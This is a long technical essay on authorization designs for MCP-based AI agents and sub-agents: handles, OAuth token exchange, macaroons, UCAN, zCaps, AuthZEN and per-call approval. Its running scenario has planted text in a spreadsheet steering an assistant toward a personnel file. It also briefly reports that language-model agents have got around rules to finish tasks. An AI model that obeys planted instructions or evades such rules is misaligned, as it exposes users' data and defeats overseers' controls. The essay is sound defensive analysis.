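According to the Model Context Protocol's security guidance, a server must not treat possession of a handle as authentication. It should store the cart under the user's identifier together with the handle, take that identifier from the verified token, and reject the handle if anyone else presents it. For servers with logins, Alexander proposes a stronger rule, "Possession is not authorization." A capability authorizes its holder without establishing who the holder is, so a capability designer could agree that possession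 doesn't authenticate anyone but would have to reject Alexander's rule, which rules out capabilities altogether.

The main reason for the rule is that handles leak. Alexander expects them to end up in chat logs, copied text and the prompts of helper agents. An attacker can also guess a handle if the server numbers its carts in order. Google Docs identifiers similarly appear in web addresses and browser histories, so an access list determines who can open each document. In Alexander's example of a missing access check, the session manager in MCP's Python developer kit looked up sessions by identifier alone, so any logged-in user who obtained someone else's identifier could take over that session.

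The proposal makes an exception for servers without logins. Such a server can check only the handle, so Alexander calls the handle a "capability token" and recommends giving it at least 128 random bits and a limited lifetime. At a billion guesses per second, an attacker would need about 5 × 10²¹ years on average to find a particular 128-bit handle.

The table compares the two arrangements.

| Event | The server accepts any holder of the handle | The server also checks the user |
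|---|---|---|
| An outsider guesses a cart number such as 1042 | The outsider gets the cart | The server refuses |
| A random handle leaks to another user through a chat log | The other user gets the cart until the handle expires | The server refuses |
| Planted text leads the assistant to another cart of the same user | The assistant can change the cart | The assistant can change the cart |
| The user deliberately gives the handle to a colleague | The colleague can use the cart | The server refuses unless it has a separate rule for sharing |

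A capability designer would reply that the leaks are a reason to keep secrets out of text, not to separate designation from authority. Long random handles already prevent guessing. Capabilities that are plain strings, like Amoeba's, can leak, but Miller and colleagues note that nearly all capability systems keep references apart from data. An MCP client could do something similar by holding the real handle and showing the model only a local label such as "cart 2". The label would give no access to someone who found it in a chat log, just as an entry number from one program's capability list gives another program no access.

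MCP currently has no standard way to mark a string in a tool's result as a handle, so a client can't reliably distinguish handles from other strings. Alexander mentions marking handles as possible future work, mainly so that software can track them when it shortens a conversation or hands work to another agent. Marking would also let a client replace handles with labels before passing the result to the model.

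The capability designer could also object that checking the user does not prevent mistakes by the user's own agent. Madabhushi gives the example of an agent that picks the wrong one of a user's three open carts, and recommends giving carts readable names and repeating the name in every reply. This should catch accidental mistakes, but it is less useful if planted text has led the agent to treat "Office supplies" as the right cart.

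The user check also makes sharing harder. Alexander objects to sessions partly because a user can't share a cart with a colleague, whereas a handle can go to anyone. But under the security guidance, the colleague's request will fail unless the server keeps a list of who may use the cart.

The guidance does keep one benefit of capabilities. If handles are random and the server checks both the handle and the user, an agent can't act on a cart until it has received that cart's handle, and an attacker who has never seen the handle can't put it in a planted instruction. A file name like layoffs.docx doesn't give this protection, because anyone can guess it. But Alexander and Madabhushi both suggest offering a tool that lists the user's carts, so that the model can recover a handle it has lost. With that tool, an agent can look up the handle itself, so planted text only needs to describe the cart.

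## Passing on part of one's authority

Suppose the assistant starts a sub-agent, a second model with its own conversation, to read budget.xlsx and return a summary. Developers split work this way to run several tasks at once and to keep long documents out of the main conversation. The sub-agent needs access to one file for a few minutes, but the assistant's token, with the scope `files:read`, gives access to 10,000 files.

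Delegation means passing on authority one holds, and attenuation means passing on only part of it. An agent that starts sub-agents needs both. The sub-agent can't open the file without delegation, but if the agent passes on all its authority, an instruction planted in the spreadsheet could lead the sub-agent to open layoffs.docx as well.

If the assistant gave the sub-agent its own token, that would be impersonation rather than delegation, according to *Delegated Authority Problem Space Report* by Bucci, Caballero and colleagues. The report compares this to a nightclub that admits anyone who knows a member's secret code. A member who tells a friend the code can't shut the friend out later without changing it, and the club can't tell which of the two came in. With delegation, the sub-agent's access would be separate from the assistant's, so someone could revoke it without revoking the assistant's,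 and a log could show which of them had acted.

Alan Karp (2025), in *Fwd*, a message to a capability mailing list, criticized a design in which a company's agent may use the same 20 MCP tools whichever employee it is working for. Karp, who has promoted capabilities for decades, would instead give the employee capabilities for the 10 tools she may use and have her delegate to the agent only the ones it needs.

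### Asking the authorization server for a smaller token

In OAuth, a client delegates through token exchange, which Jones, Nadalin and colleagues define in *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*. The client sends the authorization server a token it holds and asks for a different one. For the sub-agent, the assistant's client would send the login service a request like this, shown without the URL encoding and the client's own credentials:

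```http
POST /token HTTP/1.1
Host: login.example.com

grant_type=urn:ietf:params:oauth:grant-type:token-exchange
&subject_token=(the assistant's access token)
&subject_token_type=urn:ietf:params:oauth:token-type:access_token
&actor_token=(a token that identifies the sub-agent)
&actor_token_type=urn:ietf:params:oauth:token-type:jwt
&resource=https://docs.example.com/mcp
&scope=files:read:budget.xlsx
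```

The subject token represents the employee, whose authority the sub-agent will use. The actor token identifies the sub-agent. If the login service's policy permits the exchange, it might issue a token with these contents:

```json
{
  "iss": "https://login.example.com",
  "sub": "employee-4127",
  "aud": "https://docs.example.com/mcp",
  "scope": "files:read:budget.xlsx",
  "exp": 1796497200,
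  "act": {
    "sub": "summary-subagent",
    "act": { "sub": "desktop-assistant" }
  }
}
```

The `act` field, short for actor, shows who is using the employee's authority. The outermost entry is the current actor, and each nested entry is an earlier one. Under the standard, the document server must base its decision only on the token's main fields and the current actor. An auditor can read the history in the nested entries, but the server can't use them to refuse the call, even if it distrusts the assistant.

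If the client leaves out the actor token, the new token identifies only the employee, so the result is impersonation. Even with an actor token, the authorization server decides whether to record the sub-agent.

Token exchange can narrow authority only as finely as the available scopes allow. The request above works if the login service has a scope for each file. If it has only `files:read`, the sub-agent's token gives access to the same 10,000 files as the assistant's, and the only benefits are a shorter lifetime and a better log. Jones and colleagues also set no general rule that the new token must be narrower than the old one. They leave that to each authorization server's policy.

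Every further step requires another exchange, so if the sub-agent divides a long workbook among five helpers, somebody has to contact the login service five more times. The delay is probably small next to the time a model takes to answer. A larger difficulty is that the login service needs some way to recognize helpers that may exist for only a few seconds. It could skip authenticating them, but Jones and colleagues warn that anyone with a stolen token could then trade it for others.

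Revocation is weaker still. Suppose the employee revokes the assistant's token at 18:30 and the sub-agent's token expires at 19:00. The exchange does not tightly link the two tokens, and each deployment decides whether to pass on a revocation, so the sub-agent may keep its access for another half hour. Karp (2026) insists in *Delegation technologies* that revocation must reach everyone further down the chain, because otherwise a person who loses access can keep it through a "sock puppet", a downstream holder they control. Short token lifetimes reduce the delay before access ends. In one example from Jones and colleagues, the new token lasts 60 seconds.

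Two Internet-Drafts try to make the record of a delegation more dependable. McGuinness (2026) observes in *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* that OAuth has no consistent way to represent delegated actors across its token types. Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues (2026) add in *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* that token exchange has no common rules for preserving and checking a chain of actors over several exchanges, and they propose six ways to do so. Both drafts concern who took part in a delegation, so even a perfect record of the chain would leave the sub-agent with access to 10,000 files if no narrower scope existed.

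### A token the holder can narrow alone

A macaroon is a token whose authority the holder can narrow without contacting anyone. Birgisson, Politz and colleagues designed macaroons for web services (*Macaroons*, 2014). Each macaroon carries a list of caveats, which are conditions that a request must meet.

The design relies on HMAC, a function that takes a key and a message and returns a short value. Someone without the key can't feasibly recover it from the value or compute the value for a different message.

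Suppose the document server issues macaroons itself. It picks a secret root key K and an identifier, `id-7c41`, which it can later use to look up K and what the macaroon permits, in this case reading the employee's files. The server computes the first line below and gives the assistant's client the identifier and the signature s0. The client computes the other two lines when it starts the sub-agent.

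```
s0 = HMAC(K,  "id-7c41")
s1 = HMAC(s0, "file = budget.xlsx")
s2 = HMAC(s1, "time < 2026-12-05T19:00Z")
```

Each signature is the key for the next. The sub-agent receives the identifier, the two caveats as readable text, and s2, but not s0 or s1.

When the sub-agent calls `read_file`, the document server looks up K, recomputes the chain from the caveats in the macaroon and compares the result with s2. If they match, it checks that the request is for budget.xlsx and that the time is before 19:00. A sub-agent that wanted more access would have these options:

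| Attempt | What it requires | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the expiry caveat | s1 | Fails, because s1 was the key that produced s2 and the sub-agent can't recover it |
| Remove the file caveat but keep the expiry | HMAC(s0, expiry) | Fails, because the sub-agent doesn't have s0 |
| Change budget.xlsx to layoffs.docx | HMAC(s0, "file = layoffs.docx") and a new chain from there | Fails for the same reason |
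| Add the caveat "file = layoffs.docx" | s2 | Produces a valid signature, but no request can satisfy both file caveats |

Because every caveat must hold, adding one can never widen access. The sub-agent can narrow the macaroon again for its own helper, for example to one sheet of the workbook, if the server supports such a caveat.

The assistant still holds s0 and can make a macaroon for any file. The client's code must therefore keep s0 away from the sub-agent and use the narrowed macaroon for all the sub-agent's calls. It should also write the file caveat before any model reads the spreadsheet. If the assistant has already read a planted instruction, it may ask for a sub-agent that reads layoffs.docx, and the client will produce a valid macaroon for that file.

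A caveat can also require proof from another service. The assistant's client could add the condition that the company's login service confirms the employee is still logged in. The client creates a fresh key and puts two encrypted copies of it in the caveat, one that the login service can read and one that the document server can read. The login service checks the condition and uses the key to issue a second macaroon, valid for perhaps a minute, which the sub-agent presents together with the first. The company can then cut off the sub-agent by refusing to issue further proofs. Only macaroons with this kind of caveat need the extra request to another service.

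The document server can revoke a macaroon by deleting its root key, which also disables every macaroon derived from it. Token exchange lacks this cascade. To stop the sub-agent but not the assistant, the server would need a list of rejected macaroons, or the client would have to rely on the expiry caveat.

The main drawback of macaroons is that only a service with the root key can verify them, and anyone with that key can also forge them. Birgisson and colleagues accepted this in return for speed. On their 2.33 GHz test machine, an HMAC took 2.8 microseconds and an RSA signature took 458 microseconds. Newer signature methods have narrowed the difference.

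An OAuth access token can be a macaroon. In his slides, Madden (2024) lists standard OAuth fields such as `scope`, `aud` and `exp` as possible caveats. When a resource server queries the authorization server about such a token, the reply contains the earliest of the original expiry time and any that holders have added. A resource server that already makes such queries would need little new code. But the company would again need a scope or audience specific to budget.xlsx to restrict a token to that file using these fields. Madden also gives the lack of a standard as a reason not to use macaroons.

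### Signatures in place of hashes

Biscuit, an open-source token format, replaces the HMAC chain with public-key signatures. The issuer signs the first block of the token, which includes a new public key, and puts the matching private key in the token. To add restrictions, a holder uses that private key to sign another block, which includes another new public key, and replaces the old private key with the new one. Anyone who knows the issuer's public key can verify the result, so the document server could check a Biscuit from the login service without sharing a secret with it. Restrictions are logical rules written in a language based on Datalog. Like a macaroon, an ordinary Biscuit works for anyone who holds it.

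UCAN (User-Controlled Authorization Network) and zCaps (Authorization Capabilities) go further and tie each grant to its recipient's key. They resemble SPKI certificates, and Zagidulin and Caballero note that UCAN's designers cite SPKI as its direct ancestor. To delegate, the assistant's client signs a certificate for the sub-agent's public key. The sub-agent then signs each request with its private key, and the document server checks every certificate from the file's owner down to the sub-agent. Without the signatures and some formatting, a zCap for the job would look like this:

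```json
{
  "parentCapability": "urn:uuid:51c0...",
  "controller": "did:key:z6Mk...",
  "invocationTarget": "https://docs.example.com/files/budget.xlsx",
  "allowedAction": "read",
  "expires": "2026-12-05T19:00:00Z"
}
```

The `controller` is the sub-agent's key. If the parent zCap covers `https://docs.example.com/files`, the client can give the new zCap a narrower target by adding to the end of that address. The new zCap must not permit more actions than its parent or expire later.

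UCAN narrows commands instead of addresses. A grant for `/crud` (create, read, update and delete) covers `/crud/read`, but not `/stack/pop`. Further conditions can restrict a command's arguments, which suits MCP better than the zCap rule does, because MCP passes the file name as an argument and not as part of the address. A zCap holder signs the request body, so nobody can alter the file name in transit, but the standard rules for narrowing a zCap don't restrict the body's contents.

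| Format | How a holder narrows it | Who can verify it | What a thief needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Macaroon | Adds a caveat and computes an HMAC | A service with the root key | The token |
| Biscuit | Signs a new block with the private key in the token | Anyone with the issuer's public key | The token |
| UCAN and zCaps | Signs a certificate for the next holder's key | Anyone with the whole chain and the relevant public keys | The certificate and the holder's private key |

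Revoking a UCAN or zCap still requires a network. For zCaps, anyone in the chain can tell the resource server to stop honoring a certificate and everything derived from it. UCAN has a signed revocation command, but the method of delivering it to the servers that need it varies by deployment. In either system, if the document server is offline when the assistant revokes the sub-agent's grant, the server won't receive the revocation until it reconnects.

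### Easier to narrow and just as easy to copy

Four of Miller, Yee and Shapiro's properties are relevant to delegation. The verdicts below come from applying their tests to each family, assuming that the server enforces the restrictions correctly.

| Property | OAuth token exchange | Macaroons, Biscuit, UCAN and zCaps |
|---|---|---|
| B. Can subjects create new subjects as they run? | Only with the authorization server's cooperation, if the new subject is to have its own authority | Yes |
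| C. Does each subject manage the authorities it holds? | Partly | Yes |
| E. Are resources also subjects? | Possible, for whole services | Possible, for whole services |
| F. Must X have access to Y before X can pass an authority to Y? | No | No |

Macaroons and token exchange differ most clearly on Property B. An assistant with a macaroon can, in microseconds, start a sub-agent with authority over only one file, even if the login service doesn't support sub-agents. With token exchange, the assistant can start the sub-agent but has to ask the login service for the sub-agent's authority.

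With regard to Property C, an OAuth client can keep its tokens separate and discard those it no longer needs, but it has to ask the authorization server for a narrower token. If the document server also checks the employee's rights in an access list, much of the authority is stored with the files and the client doesn't manage it. The same would be true of a macaroon if the server checked such a list.

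Property E lets a forwarder stand in for the real file. An MCP server that relays requests to a storage service already acts as both server and client, and Jones and colleagues' main example of token exchange is a resource server that becomes a client of another service. Birgisson and colleagues describe a discussion forum that holds a macaroon for a storage service and gives its users narrower ones. But to put a forwarder in front of budget.xlsx, the assistant would have to run a service with its own address and tell the sub-agent to use it. In an object-capability system, the assistant could pass a reference to the forwarder instead of one to the file, and the sub-agent could use it in the same way.

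Both families fail Property F because their tokens are data. The sub-agent can put its macaroon in an email, a web form or the summary it returns, and whoever reads the text can open budget.xlsx until 19:00. A copied UCAN or zCap is useless without the private key, but whoever holds that key can sign a new certificate for any public key and send it over any text channel. According to Zagidulin and Caballero, UCAN's designers state that it doesn't offer confinement. Token exchange gives an authorization server somewhat more control, since the `may_act` field can list who may act for the employee. This limits who can obtain a new token, but it doesn't stop anyone from copying an ordinary bearer token.

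Self-narrowed tokens are therefore closer to the "capabilities as keys" model than to object capabilities. The holder can copy them and give them away, and usually names the file separately from the token. They improve on ordinary keys because the holder can restrict one to a single file before lending it. For the budget job, this matters more than confinement, because a thief who copies the sub-agent's macaroon gets one file for a few minutes rather than the 10,000 files available with the assistant's bearer token.

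### The Decentralized Identity Foundation's scorecard

The most detailed comparison of these systems is *Delegated Authority Evaluations*, by Dmitri Zagidulin of Interop Alliance and Juan Caballero of learningProof UG, with contributions from Deb Bucci, Agne Caunt, Makki Elfatih, Sachio Iwamoto and Alan Karp. A working group of the Decentralized Identity Foundation, which develops identity standards that don't depend on a central provider, agreed on it on 17 November 2026, but the foundation's steering committee had not yet approved it.

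Most of the criteria come from capability researcher Marc Stiegler's list of seven things people can do when they share physical objects. They can lend something without delay, lend only part of it, let the borrower lend it on, combine things borrowed from different owners, take things back, hold someone responsible, and do all this across organizations. Zagidulin and Caballero dropped the ability to combine because every capability system has it. (Property E has a similar name, "composability", but is a different criterion.) They treated speed separately and added criteria for resisting confused-deputy attacks, expressing policies, and proving that the user of a grant holds a key.

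The verdicts on OAuth and the two certificate systems are as follows.

| Criterion | OAuth 2.0/2.1 | UCAN | zCaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Can a holder delegate part of its permissions? | Only through the authorization server | Yes | Yes |
| 2. Can a record distinguish the agent from the person or company responsible for it? | Yes if clients authenticate with their own key pairs, weaker with shared secrets | Partial | Partial |
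| 3. Does it resist confused-deputy attacks? | Partial | Yes | Yes |
| 4. Can it express policies, such as use only in work hours? | Partial | Partial | Partial |
| 5. Can a recipient delegate further? | Partial | Yes | Yes |
| 6. Does it work across organizations? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 7. Can someone in the chain revoke a grant? | Partial | Yes | Yes |
| 8. Must the user of a grant prove possession of a key? (optional) | Optional, and rare in practice | Yes | Yes |

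UCAN and zCaps are the only systems in the survey with a "yes" on all five criteria about the mechanics of delegation (1, 3, 5, 6 and 7). They do worse on the other two required criteria. A certificate chain identifies keys, but it doesn't show which key belongs to an agent and which to a company. Both formats have a place for policies, but neither has an agreed vocabulary for controlling delegation, and zCap deployments leave it empty.

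The confused-deputy ratings for UCAN and zCaps are too high. OAuth gets "partial" because a token for one server, together with the address of the request, works much like a capability in practice. UCAN and zCaps get "yes" because the signed certificate contains both the resource and the permitted action. But SPKI certificates contain both too, and Miller and colleagues still found that SPKI lacks Property A. If an assistant holds one zCap for budget.xlsx and another for layoffs.docx, and its client automatically picks the certificate that matches the name the model writes, a planted instruction will work as well as it does with OAuth.

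Zagidulin and Caballero add that the protection is weaker when a certificate covers many resources. Karp goes further in W3C's *CCG Atlantic Weekly 2026-01-27* (2026), the minutes of a call among people who work on digital credentials, calling certificates that designate a set of resources a common mistake because the holder must then say separately which one it means. Bucci and colleagues suggest that such a holder first delegate to itself a certificate for only the resource it wants. An agent's client could do this before each job with little extra work, and it would help as long as the file's name came from the user and not from text the model had read.

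The scorecard's makers are not neutral. Zagidulin builds software with zCaps, and Karp has argued for capabilities for decades and edited the companion report that sets out Stiegler's list. They decided in advance not to penalize systems that can't forbid further delegation, a feature many companies ask for. However, the individual verdicts on OAuth are easy to check. Jones and colleagues' text confirms that delegation goes through the authorization server and that revocation doesn't generally cascade. The total depends more on the choice of criteria than on these verdicts. A panel of corporate security officers would probably have added a criterion for listing everyone who currently has access, and OAuth would have done better on it.

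### Whether to forbid delegation

In *Blocking Delegation is an Anti-pattern*, Karp argues against any prohibition on delegation, including SPKI's yes-or-no setting and limits on the length of a delegation chain. A permission holder who can't delegate can still share a credential or forward requests for someone else. Both methods hide who is acting, and sharing a credential usually gives away more than the one permission the other party needed.

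In Karp's best example, someone has permission to query and update a database, and the delegation chain is already at its maximum length. They want to run a query with a program they don't fully trust. Ideally they would give the program a token for queries alone, but that would make the chain one link too long. So they give the program their own credential, and now it can update the database too. The limit on chain length has prevented attenuation, the safest kind of delegation. The assistant would be in the same position if its company banned sub-agents from having their own tokens, because the easiest way to get the summary written would be to let the sub-agent use the assistant's token.

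A limit on the length of a delegation chain also depends on how other organizations' systems work. A maximum of three may suit every partner now but fail once one of them adds a step that countersigns requests. In the January call, Karp summed up the lesson as "don't prohibit what you can't prevent". Karp would instead attach a request to the token, such as "please do not delegate", let holders record why they departed from it, and look for patterns in the logs.

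Karp supports this with experience from consulting and advising, not measurements. Many organizations do run agents on shared API keys, but they may do so because it is easy, not because something stopped them from delegating. The argument is also about people, most of whom follow a reasonable request. Bucci and colleagues, whose report Karp edited, say that language-model agents have gotten around rules to finish a task. They use this to explain why bans fail, but it is at least as good a reason to doubt that an agent will comply with a request that says "please".

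The case for central control is that somebody in the company should be able to see and stop what agents do. Karp reports that "you've lost control" is the most common objection to capabilities, and answers that the control was an illusion. Karp is right about forwarded data, because no token format can stop the assistant from reading budget.xlsx and pasting its contents into another agent's prompt. But a company can have more control over credentials, because an MCP client can keep its tokens and keys where the model can't reach them. A company that controls the client's code can prevent an agent from sharing a credential far more reliably than it can prevent an employee from sharing a password.

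An authorization server also handles every exchange, so it can refuse a sub-agent that an administrator distrusts and keep a list of who holds access to budget.xlsx. When holders narrow their own tokens, nobody can produce that list, because the document server has no record of a delegation until someone uses it. If the company discovers at 18:30 that one model is leaking data, an administrator with a central record can look up which of that model's tokens are still valid. This benefit is largely potential. Zagidulin and Caballero know of no authorization server that makes such a record available.

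A company can combine central policy with tokens that their holders narrow themselves. In the January call, Karp recommended that companies keep their existing policy systems and use them to decide which capabilities each employee gets. An administrator would decide that the employee's assistant may read the document server, and the assistant would narrow that grant for each sub-agent without asking again. A company that wanted a record and a way to cut off access could have the document server issue macaroons that already require a fresh proof from the login service, since no later holder can remove that caveat. For a sub-agent that reads one file, this combination seems better than a ban or an exchange at every step.

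## Grants for a single call on a single resource

The employee's job needs two permissions, one to read budget.xlsx and one to send a single message to a single colleague. A per-call grant authorizes one tool call on one resource, and several proposals would let OAuth, or something close to it, issue such grants. The proposals differ in who decides and when. The login service could decide in advance and write the file's name into the token. The document server could decide when the call arrives, or it could describe the call to the login service, which would then issue a token for that call only.

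Some drafts in this area use the word "capability" for something other than an object capability. The Agent Authorization Profile, an expired Internet-Draft, uses "capabilities" for a list of actions that a token permits. Each entry is a more detailed scope. Anyone can write one down, and it doesn't refer to an object the way an object capability does.

### Writing the file's name into the token

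Rich Authorization Requests (RAR), an OAuth extension published in 2023 as RFC 9396, lets a client describe the access it wants as structured data. The client adds a parameter called `authorization_details` to its request for consent. For the budget file, it might contain this:

```json
[{
  "type": "file_access",
  "locations": ["https://docs.example.com/mcp"],
  "actions": ["read"],
  "identifier": "budget.xlsx"
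}]
```

The `type` determines what the other fields mean, and each service can define its own types. The consent page can now show the employee that the assistant is requesting to read budget.xlsx. After the employee approves, the login service attaches the same details to the token, and the document server compares them with the `file` argument of each call. If a comment in the spreadsheet causes the model to request layoffs.docx, the argument doesn't match and the server rejects the call.

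This format avoids some of the problems of giving every file its own scope. File names can contain spaces, and a long list doesn't have to fit into a URL, because the client can post the details directly to the login service and send the browser only a short reference. If the employee wants a summary of 50 known files, the client can put 50 entries into one request, and the employee sees one consent page.

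The login service has to be able to interpret the request, though. It handles logins for the whole company, so it has records of the employees, clients and scopes, but not of whether `budget.xlsx` exists, whether this employee may open it, or whether `finance/budget.xlsx` is the same file. The standard requires the login service, as the authorization server, to refuse types it doesn't recognize, so somebody has to set up each type beforehand.

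A company that builds both services can do that, but an assistant that has just found an unfamiliar MCP server can't count on it. Services could agree on shared types for common things such as files and messages, but committees are slow and some services wouldn't adopt them. The login service could also check with the document server before it issues the token. That works, but the token was supposed to settle the decision without involving the document server.

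A detailed token can also be out of date when the client uses it. If the employee loses access to the budget 20 minutes after the login service issues a one-hour token, a document server that checks only the signature and the details will keep serving the file for another 40 minutes. Preventing this requires an extra lookup on each call, as it does with a broad token.

Sharma, Jiang and colleagues (2026) object in *Beyond OAuth* that every value in a RAR request must be known when the user consents. Their example is an instruction to pay a quarter of a Citi balance from a Chase account, where the amount depends on a figure that Citi's server supplies later. The budget job avoids this problem because the file and the colleague are known from the start. But if the employee had asked for a summary of budget.xlsx and every file it mentions, the client would have to ask for consent again after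 reading the first file.

### Asking about each call as it arrives

The document server could instead leave the token broad and have a policy decision point check each call. A policy decision point is a service that decides whether a given subject may do a given action on a given resource. The document server, or a gateway in front of it, would be the policy enforcement point, the component that requests each decision and enforces it.

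Gazitt, Brossard and Tulshibagwale (2026), in *Authorization API 1.0*, standardize the messages between the two. The API is the main product of AuthZEN, a working group of the OpenID Foundation, and has been a final specification since January 2026, according to OpenID Foundation's *AuthZEN Working Group*. For the budget file, the enforcement point would send this:

```json
{
  "subject":  {"type": "identity", "id": "employee-4127"},
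  "action":   {"name": "read_file"},
  "resource": {"type": "file", "id": "budget.xlsx"},
  "context":  {"agent": "desktop-assistant"}
}
```

If the answer is `{"decision": true}`, the document server runs the tool. The client receives no new token. The company can write the policy using the document server's own concepts, such as files, so the login service doesn't need to support them.

Something still has to turn an MCP tool call into this request. In Tulshibagwale and Olivier (2026), in *Getting Cozy with COAZ*, the working group's two chairs announced a pair of drafts for the purpose. COAZ, short for "Compatible with OpenID AuthZEN", is a general way to map the inputs of any protocol onto an AuthZEN request, and COAZ-MCP applies it to MCP. The developers of `read_file` could declare a mapping like this one:

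```json
"evaluation": {
  "subject":  {"type": "identity", "id": "$token.sub"},
  "action":   {"name": "$tool.name"},
  "resource": {"type": "file", "id": "$params.file"},
  "context":  {"agent": "$token.?client_id"}
}
```

The enforcement point takes the employee's identifier from the token and the file name from the model's arguments. This mapping comes with the tool's description, so a company's IT staff can enforce one policy at a gateway for many MCP servers without writing code for each.

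One tool call can need more than one permission. An earlier version of the draft, *AuthZen Profile for Model Context Protocol Tool Authorization* (Tulshibagwale and Olivier, 2026), gives the example of a tool that copies a stored object. The tool needs read access to the source and write access to the destination, so the mapping lists two actions and two resources, and the enforcement point sends both questions together.

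How much this adds to a scope depends on what is being authorized. In *Updated COAZ proposal*, a working-group message from March, Auto (2026) distinguished permission to call a tool from permission to use the resource behind it, and thought COAZ would likely be used for the second. The distinction matters for the budget job because checking whether this employee may use `read_file` nearly repeats the check that `files:read` already provides. COAZ-MCP supplies a default mapping for every MCP method, but a default can't identify which of a tool's arguments names the resource, so the tool's developers have to write that mapping themselves.

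COAZ and COAZ-MCP are both at Draft 1. They must pass through the "Implementer's Draft" stage before the foundation can make them final.

### Calls that need someone's approval

Some calls should go ahead only after a particular person agrees. *AuthZEN Access Request and Approval Profile* (McGuinness, 2026) adds a kind of denial with instructions for requesting access. An experimental MCP proposal, SEP-2848 ("Asynchronous Approval for Tool Calls"), applies this to tool calls. Suppose the employee asks the assistant to compare budget.xlsx with layoffs.docx, and company policy requires the head of personnel to approve any agent's access to personnel files.

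1. The assistant calls `read_file` for layoffs.docx. The decision point denies the call but marks the denial as one that someone can appeal.

2. The document server files an access request tied to that denial, so nobody can use the request for a different file. It gives the client a task handle in place of the file's contents.

3. The client checks the task from time to time. The head of personnel approves the request, perhaps hours later.

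4. The document server asks the decision point again. If the answer is now yes, it runs the tool and returns the file through the task.

The second question in step four distinguishes this design from handing out a token. Under McGuinness's profile, the original denial stands, and the approval is only one input to the next decision. If the employee loses access to personnel files while the request is waiting, the call fails even though the head of personnel approved it.

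The best argument for deciding at the moment of the call is that access can end quickly. A company that dismisses someone wants that person's agents to lose access immediately. How quickly they lose it still depends on how current the decision point's data is and whether the enforcement point caches earlier decisions.

A related AuthZEN draft gives up part of this advantage by letting an approved request result in an OAuth token, which the document server can verify without contacting another service. Zagidulin and Caballero note that withdrawing access then depends again on the token's lifetime or on a query to its issuer.

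Both AuthZEN drafts on access requests are at Draft 1. SEP-2848 relies on MCP tasks, which Model Context Protocol's *Tasks* describes as handles that let a client collect a result later. According to the Agentic AI Foundation, the July 2026 revision moved tasks from the main protocol to a separate extension. A server can therefore use them only with clients that announce support.

### Whose authority answers the question

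Suppose the policy has no rule about personnel files, and a comment in budget.xlsx causes the model to request layoffs.docx, which the employee is allowed to open. The enforcement point builds a correct authorization request, and the decision point approves it.

Zagidulin and Caballero conclude that AuthZEN on its own is a system of ambient authority, because it bases decisions on the subject's standing permissions while the requester supplies the resource's name separately. In their view, COAZ makes the authorization question more accurate but doesn't change where the authority comes from. They rate AuthZEN "no" for resistance to confused deputies and OAuth "partial".

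Tulshibagwale and Olivier present COAZ-MCP as a remedy for "a 'confused deputy problem'", but they describe a different failure, in which permission to use a tool gives users access to records they shouldn't reach. COAZ-MCP addresses that failure, so an employee who can't open layoffs.docx can't get it through `read_file` either. COAZ-MCP wouldn't have stopped the attack on Hardy's compiler, because the compiler had the rights it used.

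A policy can depend on more than the employee's rights. In Tulshibagwale and Olivier's example, the agent looks up a customer and gives the number of the case it is working on. A policy could then allow lookups only of customers who belong to that case. But the mapping takes the case number from the tool's arguments, which the model writes. An attacker who plants an instruction containing another customer's number can include a matching case number too.

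The rule would be much stronger if the case number came from the token, where the model can't change it. COAZ allows for fields that must come from a trusted input. Someone would have to issue a token for each case, so the company would be using both designs, with the token limiting the job and the decision point checking current rights. Using both seems better than choosing one, at least for sensitive files.

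Zagidulin and Caballero would use AuthZEN in two places. A resource owner's policy engine could use it to decide which capabilities to give to which people, and a server could consult it internally after verifying a capability. They also warn about AuthZEN's search function, which lists the resources a subject may use. An assistant with access to that function could get a list of every file the employee can open. Anyone who had planted an instruction where the assistant would read it could get the same list through the assistant, and would no longer have to guess file names like layoffs.docx.

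### A token for one transaction

*OAuth Transaction Authorization Challenge* (Rosomakho, Campbell and colleagues, 2026) combines the two approaches. The server that receives a call describes it, and the authorization server obtains approval and issues a token for that call. This suits the second half of the budget job well, because a sent message can't be taken back.

The assistant calls `send_mail` with its ordinary token and a header announcing that it can handle a challenge. The mail server refuses with status 401 and returns a signed description of the call, which might contain this:

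```json
{
  "iss": "https://mail.example.com/mcp",
  "aud": "https://login.example.com",
  "iat": 1796493600,
  "exp": 1796493900,
  "jti": "c81f40d2",
  "txn": "5b0e97aa",
  "authorization_details": [{
    "type": "mail_message",
    "actions": ["send"],
    "recipient": "colleague@example.com"
  }],
  "reason": "Sending mail through an agent requires approval."
}
```

The client verifies the mail server's signature and may show the contents to the employee before sending them on, since the description can itself be sensitive. It then posts the challenge to the login service and polls for the result, by default waiting at least five seconds between attempts. The login service determines who has to approve, which might be the employee, a manager or the owner of some other resource. After approval, it issues a token with the same transaction number and with details no broader than those in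 the challenge. In the draft's example of a £5,000 payment, the token lasts two minutes.

The client repeats the call with the new token, and the mail server checks that the transaction number and the details match. It must refuse the token for any other operation. The draft recommends accepting each token only once for actions that are high-impact or have a further effect when repeated.

Rosomakho and colleagues assume that the agent can't be trusted to describe its own request. Whoever approves the call must therefore see a description from the mail server's signed challenge, not one the agent wrote. The server then receives a token proving that someone approved the call, which an ordinary confirmation prompt in the assistant doesn't provide.

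The design also eases the vocabulary problem, because the client doesn't have to work out which details the server expects. The login service still has to decide whether the details describe the operation well enough, but it can show the approver the mail server's `reason` text.

If a planted instruction changes the recipient to a stranger, the employee will see the stranger's address and can refuse. If it changes the summary instead, the employee may see nothing wrong, because the details above don't include the message text. The draft leaves binding more of the original request, for example with a hash of the text, to later profiles. The mail server also decides which calls to challenge, so the others go through on the ordinary token.

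The proposal is an individual Internet-Draft from June 2026 and expires on 27 December unless updated. It also requires an endpoint that authorization servers don't normally have. MCP doesn't refer to the proposal.

### The task that joins the calls

Suppose the company adopts the best version of each design. The document server has a grant to read budget.xlsx, and the mail server has a grant to send one message. Neither grant records that the two belong to the same job. The employee may have to approve both grants for a single request, and an auditor reconstructing the job has to match the two servers' logs by time and client name. If three servers each use a different authorization server, each authorization server has to determine separately what the employee wanted.

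The gap affects security as well as convenience. A request for layoffs.docx looks suspicious only to someone who knows that the task was to summarize the budget. The document server checks only that the employee is valid, the agent is known and the file is permitted. A grant that named the task would let the server compare the request with the task. This would require a task identifier that both servers recognized, a single approval for the task, and an orderly way to add permissions if the task turned out to need more. The drawback is that two services could also use the identifier to link their records about one person.

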